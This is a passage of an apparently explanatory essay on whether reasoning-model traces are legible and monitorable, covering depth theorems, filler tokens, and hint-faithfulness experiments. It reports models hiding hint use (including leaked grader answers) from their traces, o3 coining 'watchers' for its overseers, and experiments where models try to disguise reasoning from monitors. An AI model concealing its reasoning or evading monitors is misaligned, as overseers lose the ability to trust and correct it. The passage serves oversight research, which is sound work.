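The more legible version of the model also did better. Of the 60 least legible traces in the original run, 42 led to wrong answers. On questions whose original traces had an average score of 7 or more, the model was wrong 78% of the time with the first host and 48% with the second. The most likely explanation is that a fault in the first host's setup caused the gibberish. If the gibberish had been a private code that the model relied on, running the same model elsewhere should not have removed it and improved accuracy.

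Jose replied that the repeat was "pretty convincing" and that the paper did not support some of its claims. He defended the narrower claim that illegible reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. When he sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall. On individual questions, legible traces sometimes did better and sometimes worse. A model may still get some use out of text that people cannot read, but the R1 experiment is no longer good evidence that it does so routinely.

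Other traces are readable with some effort, like a colleague's notes. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* looks at DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers rewarded shorter traces. On long logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model drops verbs and then spaces, and shortens the animals' names to a couple of letters. It seems to be inventing a compressed language to save tokens.

The shorthand doesn't save tokens in these examples. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out in full. Writing "Dg" is quicker for a person with a pen but takes a model more tokens, so the model has probably copied the habit from people's notes.

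The occasional Chinese words in these traces support the same conclusion. One trace contains 也不知到, which makes no sense, where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit. The last characters of the two phrases sound the same, so someone typing Chinese phonetically on an English keyboard could easily pick the wrong one. Models don't type, so this one presumably learned the mistake from text typed by people.

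This is good evidence about where the style comes from, but copied shorthand can still store information. A line such as "Dg after Ct" may be a clumsy imitation of a human note and also hold the fact the model needs for its next step. The model would then be writing the line to store that fact, and wording it that way out of habit.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models switch languages in their traces but tend to answer in the language of the question. They mix languages more on harder tasks, for example in college mathematics than in elementary mathematics. The study suggests that training rewards the answer and doesn't constrain the trace, so a model can use whichever language helps. Mixing would then be a feature of writing for oneself. But the trend doesn't show that the foreign words help, and the typing mistake shows that at least some of them come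 from imitation. The evidence is stronger that models adapt the language of their answers to a reader.

OpenAI's models have produced stranger text. Comments on the same post quote the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the trace of o3, a 2025 reasoning model. They also cite the safety lab Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in the later GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were also more common when the model was stuck in a loop. Two commenters who disagreed about much else agreed that o3's repeated words probably weren't useful.

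People disagree about whether reasoning traces drift away from ordinary English by default. Some argue that words change their meaning over training unless developers intervene, and that readable traces from some companies may only show that those companies intervened. Others point out that models from many developers write close to ordinary English, and that o3 is the outlier. Outsiders rarely know how a company trained its traces, so they can't settle the question by observing that the traces are readable.

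Private language can be harder to notice when it uses ordinary words. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3 as OpenAI trained it to be more capable. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in the early traces but later became more common, and they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing the model, outside the scenario it had been given. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this. GPT-5 may do something similar. The evaluation group METR remarked that it sometimes attributed its tests to the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may not be mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or testing.

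Of all these examples, "watchers" is the most similar to the kitchen door. Its meaning is stable enough for the model to keep using it, but a stranger misreads it without noticing. With gibberish, a monitor can at least tell that it doesn't understand. Still, nobody has shown that the model needed the word "watchers". Replacing it with "graders" could test this.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the colour-naming one. They gave weaker models incomplete traces from stronger models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task, which they call transfer utility. Across 84,000 traces from 12 models and three tasks, the traces of the best-performing models and the most efficient models were the least useful to other models.

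A strong model's reasoning trace can be like private notes, skipping steps that the model doesn't need to write down and that a weaker model cannot fill in. This matters for oversight because companies often use a cheaper model as the monitor. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that transfer utility predicts how well weak monitors can verify traces full of mathematical or logical steps, though less so for traces that depend on facts. However, a weak model may also struggle with a trace because the ideas in it are hard, rather than because steps are missing. In the human experiments, the author and the stranger were about equally capable, so the difference in how well they did came from the wording. To separate the two explanations for models, researchers would need to give the traces to models as strong as the ones that wrote them.

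### Raw traces and summaries

Users and outside researchers often don't see the trace itself, and companies may show them a more presentable summary instead. Suppose the trace reads "14, so 28 left. no, 27. Dg can't be 3rd then." The summary might describe this as the model working out the remaining places in the order. That is easier to read, but it leaves out the figures, the correction and the unusual abbreviation.

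A summary of a reasoning trace is meant for a reader, whatever role the trace itself plays. Editing the summary will not change the answer, because the model never read it. A summary that is clear and free of foreign words is only weak evidence that the trace is too. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures readability only in models whose raw traces the researchers could obtain.

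Researchers can't always read a model's raw reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested seven models, and its monitor read the raw traces of four. For the other three, all from the Claude 4.5 family, the monitor read summaries because Anthropic's interface didn't return the raw traces. Any customer monitoring those models would have the same limitation. If the monitor missed a warning sign in one of them, the model may never have written it down, or the summary may have left it out. Comparing detection rates between the two groups therefore mixes differences in how the models reason with differences in what their developers show.

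Access to models' reasoning varies between companies and between one company's products. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors offered in May 2026, reports that Google showed its models' thinking in a console for developers, but its documentation was less clear about what software could retrieve automatically. OpenAI gave customers summaries and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves.

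## Multi-step problems in which later steps read earlier tokens

A raw trace is most useful to an overseer when the model needed to write it to reach its answer. We can expect this on hard problems mainly because of how information moves through a transformer.

### How a result gets back to the first layer

The network processes each token in the text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes an internal state for each token, which is a list of up to thousands of numbers. To compute a token's state at layer 10, it uses the layer 9 states of that token and the tokens before it. Attention brings in the information from the earlier tokens. Information can therefore move to higher layers and later tokens, but never back to lower layers.

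Each token the model writes, however, enters at the bottom of the next stack. Suppose a model with 40 layers works out at layer 30 that 28 items remain. For the next token, layers 31 to 40 can use this result but layers 1 to 30 can't, so a further calculation that takes 20 layers won't fit. If the model writes "28", the number enters at the bottom and the calculation can use all 40 layers.

Trained models run into this limit. To name the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands, a network must find India before it can find New Delhi. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such questions. Biran and colleagues found that models often fail because they find the intermediate fact too late, and that feeding it back into an earlier layer can correct the error. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy substantially by giving lower layers access to information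 from higher ones. Standard transformers lack that connection, but writing "India" has much the same effect.

### Forty swaps

Suppose a puzzle starts with ten objects in a row, lists 40 swaps, such as "swap the third and the seventh", and asks for the final order. Suppose too that the model can follow at most eight swaps before it has to write down the current order. It then has to write at least four intermediate orders before the answer, after swaps 8, 16, 24 and 32. Three would be too few, because they would divide the 40 swaps into four stretches, and at least one stretch would contain ten or more swaps.

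Even so, the text has to include only five of the 40 orders that the swaps produce, counting the answer. An overseer can check that swaps 9 to 16 lead from one written order to the next, but can't see how the network worked out the second order.

The limit of eight is invented, and a real model's limit is hard to work out because the network doesn't have to take the swaps one at a time. It could combine swap 1 with swap 2, swap 3 with swap 4 and so on, all at once, then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the number of pieces, so eight swaps would take three rounds and 40 would take six. A model with dozens of layers might have room for six rounds if it had learned the method. A long list of steps therefore doesn't prove that a model must write out intermediate results, because it has to do so only if even the best parallel method needs more layers than it has.

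### What the theorems prove

Theorists make this precise by treating a calculation as a circuit of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each gate needs the previous one's output. In TC⁰, the class of highly parallel problems that also limits what filler tokens can do, depth stays fixed however long the input is. In NC¹, which contains TC⁰, depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

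Researchers have proved that standard mathematical models of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if they write no trace. Most theorists believe that the larger classes contain problems outside TC⁰, but this was still unproven as of the August 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The results below depend on this assumption.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two school exercises, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. They assumed that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real ones do. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly for inputs of every length, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input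 length. With a trace, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the input.

In the proof by Feng and colleagues, each line of the trace carries out one operation and copies down the rest, so 2 × (3 + 4) − 5 becomes 2 × 7 − 5. They explain that answering directly is hard because the work divides poorly into parallel parts, not because there is too much of it. Writing out the steps removes this obstacle because the model's "effective depth" grows with the number of steps it writes.

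*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. For each gate, the transformer looks up the two input values, computes the output and writes it as a 0 or a 1. The next step reads that value at layer 1, so all the model's layers are available for further computation.

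They also trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, a task much like the swaps. Without a trace, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements could solve the task.

This could have been because those models had received more information during training. To check, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without letting them read their predictions back. These models did worse, especially those with few layers, so the benefit came largely from reading the results back. The experiment is strong evidence for the storage role, although the researchers, not the models, designed the trace.

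How much a model has to write also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how traces of different lengths add to what a transformer can compute on an input of n tokens, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Length of trace | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and nobody had found a concrete problem where it helps |
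| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as following swaps of five objects |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time |

The gains in the last two rows require small changes to the standard design, including a more flexible way of rescaling the numbers between layers. The limits hold with or without those changes.

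Li and colleagues explain why a very short trace adds so little. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a trace of log n tokens is about 10 tokens long. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible traces. A shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it, so the model gains almost nothing by writing the trace.

These theorems establish that some setting of the network's weights would work, but training may never find it, so they don't show what a trained model will do. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a deep enough network can solve any single puzzle without a reasoning trace. For any fixed depth, there is an input length at which the model must start writing out intermediate steps, but the theorems don't give that length for a particular model.

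### What can stay in the cache

One objection is that the model also stores information outside the text. While the model writes, the software keeps internal states from earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which the model uses when it produces later tokens. When attention picks out the "28" in a trace, it retrieves the network's internal state at that position, which can hold much more than the number. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) shows that the cache alone contains enough information to judge a problem's difficulty and decide whether the model should reason for longer.

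Levy and colleagues reply that the text fully determines these states, but a reader may still be unable to infer them from it. A better reply is that cached states, like all the others, are available only to higher layers. The cache lets a model keep many results side by side, but it can't lengthen the chain of steps beyond the number of layers. The theorems already account for the cache, since Merrill and Sabharwal let each step use all the earlier internal states.

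Any result that the network computes at a high layer and needs again at a lower one must therefore pass through a token. If the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. Ten objects can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and specifying one of them takes 21.8 bits, so each full order in the swap puzzle needs at least two tokens. The four intermediate orders need at least eight tokens in total.

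Everything else can stay inside the network. For example, if a model can work out from its instructions within a few layers that a certain answer would please the user, it can recompute this at every token or retrieve it from the cache. That preference could then influence each step without being written out. The depth argument gives an overseer reason to expect the intermediate results of a long plan in the trace, but much less reason to expect the motive there.

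### The argument for oversight

Based on these results, Korbak and colleagues claim that a transformer must use its trace as working memory on hard enough problems. They also expect traces to be readable by default, and they call these two ideas together the "externalized reasoning property".

The theorems support only the claim about working memory. In the proof by Li and colleagues, the trace is a string of 0s and 1s that a reader couldn't interpret without a diagram of the circuit. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give its tokens meanings quite different from their usual ones, or write down harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

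Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, to require planning that is too difficult to do without written reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives some theoretical support. Under widely held conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard form of planning in which actions have uncertain results. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning. A model that already controls something important might do damage with very little reasoning.

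In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says that people overstate how unfaithful reasoning traces are because researchers often test models on tasks that don't require a trace. That criticism may apply to experiments in which a model follows a hint, since doing so takes little work.

The argument would be more useful if overseers knew how much computation a given model can do between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of simple operations a model can carry out without passing through a step that people can interpret. They count operations rather than layers because layers vary in how much they do. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals.

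The calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models are 4,490 operations for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Longer texts make little difference. At the smallest model's maximum text length, only 120 of the 4,490 operations depend on length. These upper limits can't be converted into a number of swaps or planning steps, but they suggest that making models bigger has increased their width much more than their depth.

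Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque serial depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, though designs that pass internal states back to the bottom layers could increase it greatly. Their version of the measure counts ordinary text tokens as interpretable even if training has made the trace unreadable. A model with a low score therefore has to pass long calculations through the text, but people may still be unable to follow them.

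*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises a draft over several rounds. The model's depth depends heavily on whether the drafts count as interpretable. It is at most 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model if they do, and 28.6 times if they don't.

### Changing a carry

Experiments can show whether a model uses what it writes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. Levy and colleagues cite the paper among studies in which models ignored details in their own text.

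However, an unchanged answer doesn't rule out storage. In the tyre-repair trace from the previous section, the model worked out $40 twice, so deleting one copy would have left the other. A model might also correct a planted mistake. To test for storage well, researchers need to change a value, remove everything after it and predict exactly what should happen next.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They trained it on long multiplication and on finding the path with the highest total through a grid of numbers. Without a reasoning trace, the model began to struggle when both numbers in a multiplication had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With a trace, it was almost always right.

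The researchers first removed the explanatory words, so that a line such as "7*8=56, digit 8, carry 5" became little more than "7*8 8 5". Models trained on these shortened traces did as well as those trained on the full ones, and sometimes better, so the models needed only the figures for this task.

Next, the researchers changed one figure in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. To multiply 8,493 by 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. Then 9 × 7 = 63, plus the carried 2, makes 65. When the researchers changed the carry from 2 to 4, the sum became 67 and the model's result changed from 59,451 to 59,471, the answer that follows from the altered carry. Across 9,999 multiplications with one edit each, the final answer matched the one implied by the edit in 7,383 cases, or 74%. The match rate was higher on the grid puzzle.

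An error of exactly 20 distinguishes storage from a mere reaction to changed text. It would also be unexpected if the model had worked out its answer in advance.

Almost half of the 2,616 failures came from shortcuts, mostly where one of the digits was 0 or 1. In one example, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000. The model altered the next digit to match, but then ignored both and copied 7,967 into the result. Training had taught it to write out the working, but it had an easier way to get the answer. Later steps can therefore depend on the figure in one line of a trace but not on the figure in the next, even when the two lines look the same.

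Zhu and colleagues also replaced the written figures with special tokens that held whole numbers in a numerical code. Performance on multiplication hardly changed, so the figures didn't have to be human-readable. But when they merged neighbouring results in the grid puzzle, so that the network had to do up to three times as much work between tokens, accuracy fell to almost zero for larger numbers. The depth argument predicts this drop if a model has to do too much work before writing the next token.

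The study's main weakness is that the researchers taught one small model to write these particular traces. The result shows that a trace can work like a set of stored variables, but it doesn't show that the sprawling traces of a large reasoning model work this way.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes a fuller comparison that could help with other models. It would measure a model's performance with no trace, its own trace, a correct trace supplied by the experimenter, that supplied trace with a small error added, and an irrelevant trace of the same length. If the small error lowers performance and the irrelevant trace doesn't improve it, the model is relying on the trace's content. Boman has not yet reported results.

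### Dots and memory blocks

If irrelevant text helps, the model is gaining something from the extra tokens themselves. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) reviews early attempts to show this, which mostly failed. Lanham and colleagues found that adding filler tokens didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Pfau and colleagues later got filler tokens to help on artificial problems, but only with training designed for the purpose.

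Pfau and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of filler dots and traces whose steps depended on the particular problem. These models got no benefit from filler on the longer problems. Learning to use written results does not seem to teach a model to do unwritten computation while it outputs dots.

Recent large models can benefit somewhat from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks such as adding two facts together. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy on that task from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On another two-step task, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

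Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the one-way flow of information. Tokens that come before the question can't draw on it, so the network can't use them to work on the problem. Since the dots contain nothing about the problem, these gains are good evidence for the extra-computation role, but they are fairly small, and the tasks needed only a couple of steps.

Aichberger and Hochreiter went further by training models to use filler. They added "memory blocks" after the question, each made of a few special tokens that are the same for every problem. The model was first trained to predict the next step of a written solution from its internal states at the blocks, and then to predict only the final answer. They compared this model with models trained to answer directly and models trained to write out their steps. All were tested on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics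 problems.

| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Memory blocks gave almost three-quarters of the improvement of a written trace in the two smaller models, and about two-fifths in the largest. They were also much faster. The largest model took 28 milliseconds to begin its answer with memory blocks and 754 milliseconds with a written trace. This speed gives developers a commercial reason to pursue such methods.

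Aichberger and Hochreiter call the blocks working memory, and the internal states at the blocks came to differ from one problem to another. But the visible tokens never change, so an overseer learns nothing from reading them. These findings therefore count here as extra computation, even though the network may be storing intermediate results in its internal states.

The model processes the question and all the blocks in a single forward pass, so it can't feed anything it works out there back into the first layer. Adding blocks gives it more room to compute without adding depth, so however well it learned to use them, they could not replace a written trace on a puzzle with enough swaps. Written traces still do better in the table, which is consistent with this, though the experiment didn't separate depth from other advantages of writing.

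### When the content is wrong

Traces that contain wrong information have produced more awkward results. Li and colleagues mention earlier studies in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still improved a model's answers. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training transformers from scratch on solutions and traces from a formal solver, a program whose steps they could check automatically.

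Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained only on solutions, but they sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. The researchers then trained other models on traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied. These models did about as well as the ones trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

This is hard to explain by storage. A trace from an unrelated problem doesn't contain the intermediate results for the current one, either in plain language or in encoded form, and training on such traces gives a model no reason to write those results in its own traces. The extra tokens may have provided more computation, or the irrelevant traces may have improved training in some other way. Comparing the models' performance with their traces, without them, and with dots in their place would help separate these explanations.

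The results probably differ from those of the multiplication experiment because the tasks differ. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained could not multiply large numbers without a trace, and changing the figures stored in the trace changed its answers. The models trained on irrelevant traces could evidently solve their problems without using the figures. The depth argument applies only to problems that a model can't solve that way.

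*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same research group, warns against assuming that a correct or readable trace leads to a correct answer, or that a long trace shows how hard the problem was. The experiments support both warnings. They don't show that traces are meaningless in general, because a model trained from scratch on a solver's output has never learned what words mean to people.

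Levy and colleagues take a position between these views. The tokens matter, but they need to hold only what the next step requires, as in the whiteboard analogy. A program for the Catalan numbers could work out two entries at a time and write only every second one, giving 1, 5, 42, so the record would leave out half of the results as well as the rule.

They also suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve the model as a code for something else. An edit can test this, but reading the phrase cannot refute it. For example, their program adds ten to everything it writes, so its record reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. If the 15 were changed to 16, someone who took the figures at face value would multiply and add them to predict 1,024 as the next entry. The program would subtract ten from each figure, get 44 and write 54, and the wrong prediction would reveal that the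 figures were in code.

By this test, the figures in the multiplication traces meant what they appeared to mean, since the model treated an altered carry of 4 as a 4. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the researchers had trained the model on traces in which digits had their usual meanings. The test would be more informative on a model that had developed its own way of writing through reinforcement learning, but it would also be harder to run. Zhu and colleagues used artificial tasks because intermediate results are difficult to pick out in more realistic ones, and an experimenter who doesn't know which words hold a result can't predict what changing them should do.

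## Hints that change an answer without being mentioned

The hint test avoids this problem because researchers change the question instead of the trace. They add a hint that sways the model's answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that most claims about unfaithful traces rely on this test, so it matters what the test measures.

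### Scoring a hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say C. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges the professor's influence. Otherwise, the researcher sets the case aside.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those 200 traces include a statement that the model relied on the hint. The score excludes the 800 questions without a switch, so it is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.

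Suppose another 70 traces mention the professor but then argue for B as if the suggestion had made no difference. If a mention alone counts, the score rises to 120 ÷ 200, or 60%, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

Some answers would also have switched without the hint, because models often answer the same question differently on a second try. Suppose 60 answers switched to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If chance switches spread evenly across the options, that is about 30 per option, so perhaps 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer were also due to chance. Without them, the score is 50 ÷ 170, or 29%.

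### Hints that give the answer away

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). As the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the paper used sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the final answers, but the traces did not mention it. If a question could affect the answer only through the trace, similar traces should have led to the same answer. They led to different answers, so part of the question's influence must have bypassed the trace.

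Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Acknowledgment varied widely with the type of hint. In Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the acknowledgment score was 60% for an expert's opinion and 0% for leaked code from the grading program.

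Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, which produced 10,276 switches to a hinted answer. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) then scored the same traces in several ways. The lenient method accepted any trace in which a keyword search found a reference to the hint, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Under the strict method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

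| What the hint tells the model | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model itself chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags attached to the question list B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found B | 88.4% | 79.4% |
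| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two methods' results differed most for the professor hint. A typical disputed trace includes the professor's suggestion, followed by a claim that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The lenient method counts this as an acknowledgement of the hint, but the strict method doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as independent. Of the 2,034 switches that followed this hint, 883 counted as acknowledged under only the lenient method and 2 under only the strict one.

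Each method is only partly right. A bare mention is useful to an overseer, who can ask the question again without mentioning the professor. But the model's claim that it reached B independently is doubtful, because it had given a different answer before it saw the hint.

The choice of method can also change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 on the lenient score and seventh on the strict one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. But Young's hints were more explicit, and the hosted model may have changed since the earlier study.

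### Replications on newer models

From May 2025, Anthropic stated in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that recent Claude models rarely followed hints and that the test had therefore become less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, checked this in 2026 by testing thirty models with the six hints from Chen and colleagues. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. People designed the experiments, and an automated research system ran them.

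Every Claude model tested still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less than those in the original study. Fable 5 followed incorrect hints most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's opinion, but a black square beside the option presented as correct, repeated through ten worked examples, still moved it to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often. The GPT-5.6 models rarely did, although they were among the most likely to follow incorrect hints. However, the judge saw only summaries of their reasoning, and those summaries may have omitted mentions of the hints.

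Redwood Research could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 results. In its replication, R1 followed incorrect hints much less often than in the original study, and Redwood could not explain why. R1 also had a higher faithfulness score, which may be partly due to the model used as the judge. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the traces, the score was close to the published figure, but Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the same traces acknowledged the hints much more often.

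All thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hints were wrong than when they were right. Chance explains part of this difference. Researchers can test a correct hint only on questions that the model first got wrong, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without the hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on GPQA without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of them correctly the second time. These switches all land on the correct answer, so a correction that assumes chance switches are spread evenly across the options misses many of them.

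Redwood Research therefore asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the ones that the model got right at least once, about 41%. The median gap between wrong and right hints fell from 34 percentage points to 19, but it remained in all thirty models. Perhaps a hint that points to the right answer makes a sound argument easier to find, and the model can then write out that argument without mentioning the hint, whereas a wrong answer has no sound argument to support it.

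### Clues that the model has to work out

The six hints all state or mark the answer, so they can't show what happens when a hint takes effort to use. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) varied how much effort its hints took to use.

METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Qwen3 235B, and gave each model only problems that the model had failed in all ten earlier attempts. If a model then answered correctly when given a clue, the clue was almost certainly the reason.

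The easiest of the 131 clues stated the answer. In a harder one, a note about a software update gave the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

METR measured a clue's difficulty by asking each model to give the answer immediately, with no trace, on about 100 variations of the clue. It classed a clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a trace if the model was right at most 1% of the time. The expert, metadata and grader hints from Anthropic's tests were trivial for all three models.

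METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one required only that it show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the trace describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, then adds 7 and answers 23. This trace fails the strict test because it gives a false source for the expression, but it passes the relaxed test because it shows the steps. A trace that attributes the 23 to divine inspiration and shows no working fails both.

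Of 21,272 traces for clues that required a trace, only three plausibly failed the relaxed test. Models did not reliably pass the strict test, even with difficult clues. They wrote down the working far more consistently than they named its source, as we would expect if the trace serves as storage. To reach 4,056, a model may need to write down 54, but it doesn't need to mention that it found the sum in a note about a software update.

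In one exception that is hard to explain, the clue was the length of the same Latin phrase plus 59, which the model should not have been able to calculate without writing out the steps. Its trace covered only the original problem, but its answer was 113, as the clue implied. METR notes that a trace on another subject still provides many forward passes, and the network might solve the clue during any of them. That would be a case of extra computation. METR also warns that its labels for these rare cases could be wrong.

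METR then tested whether a monitor could recognize clue use without knowing that a clue existed. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, and cleared 96.2% of those in which a model had solved the problem honestly. It still caught about 99% of clue use when the clues were trivial, although many of those traces were unfaithful. A trace that fails to solve a hard problem but still ends with the right number is suspicious, whatever explanation it contains.

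A false-alarm rate of 3.8% is a problem when the behaviour is rare. If 10 of 10,000 traces involved a clue, this monitor would probably catch all 10 but would also flag about 380 honest ones. The experiment may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The models often ignored clues by default, so METR pushed them to use the clues with unusual prompts. The honest traces came from problems the models could sometimes solve, while the others came from problems they couldn't, so the two groups differed in more than clue use. Many of the clues were close variants of one another, so the 21,272 traces provide less evidence than the same number of independent traces would.

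Emmons and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They asked models to hide their reasoning from a monitor. In one task, which METR (2025) describes, a model had to answer a difficult biology, chemistry or physics question while making its reasoning appear to be about another of these subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed to fool the monitor on their own. Models succeeded only with substantial help, such as evasion strategies written by people or repeated chances to improve against the monitor (Tekofsky, 2025, *What's your AI thinking?*).

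The models in that study wrote their reasoning between special tags when prompted, not in the private trace of a reasoning model. Developers train models to control this kind of text, so the models' failure to disguise it is good evidence that they needed its content. It doesn't show that a model trained to conceal its reasoning would also fail.

### Storage and the rival explanations

The depth argument accounts well for the difference between METR's trivial and difficult clues. A model can consult a trivial clue in the prompt whenever it needs to, but it has to write down some of the results when it decodes a difficult one.

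Because a model has no need to store a simple hint, it can leave the hint out, but something else must determine whether it does. All the hints in Young's table are about equally easy to read, yet the strict score ranges from 35.5% to 79.4%.

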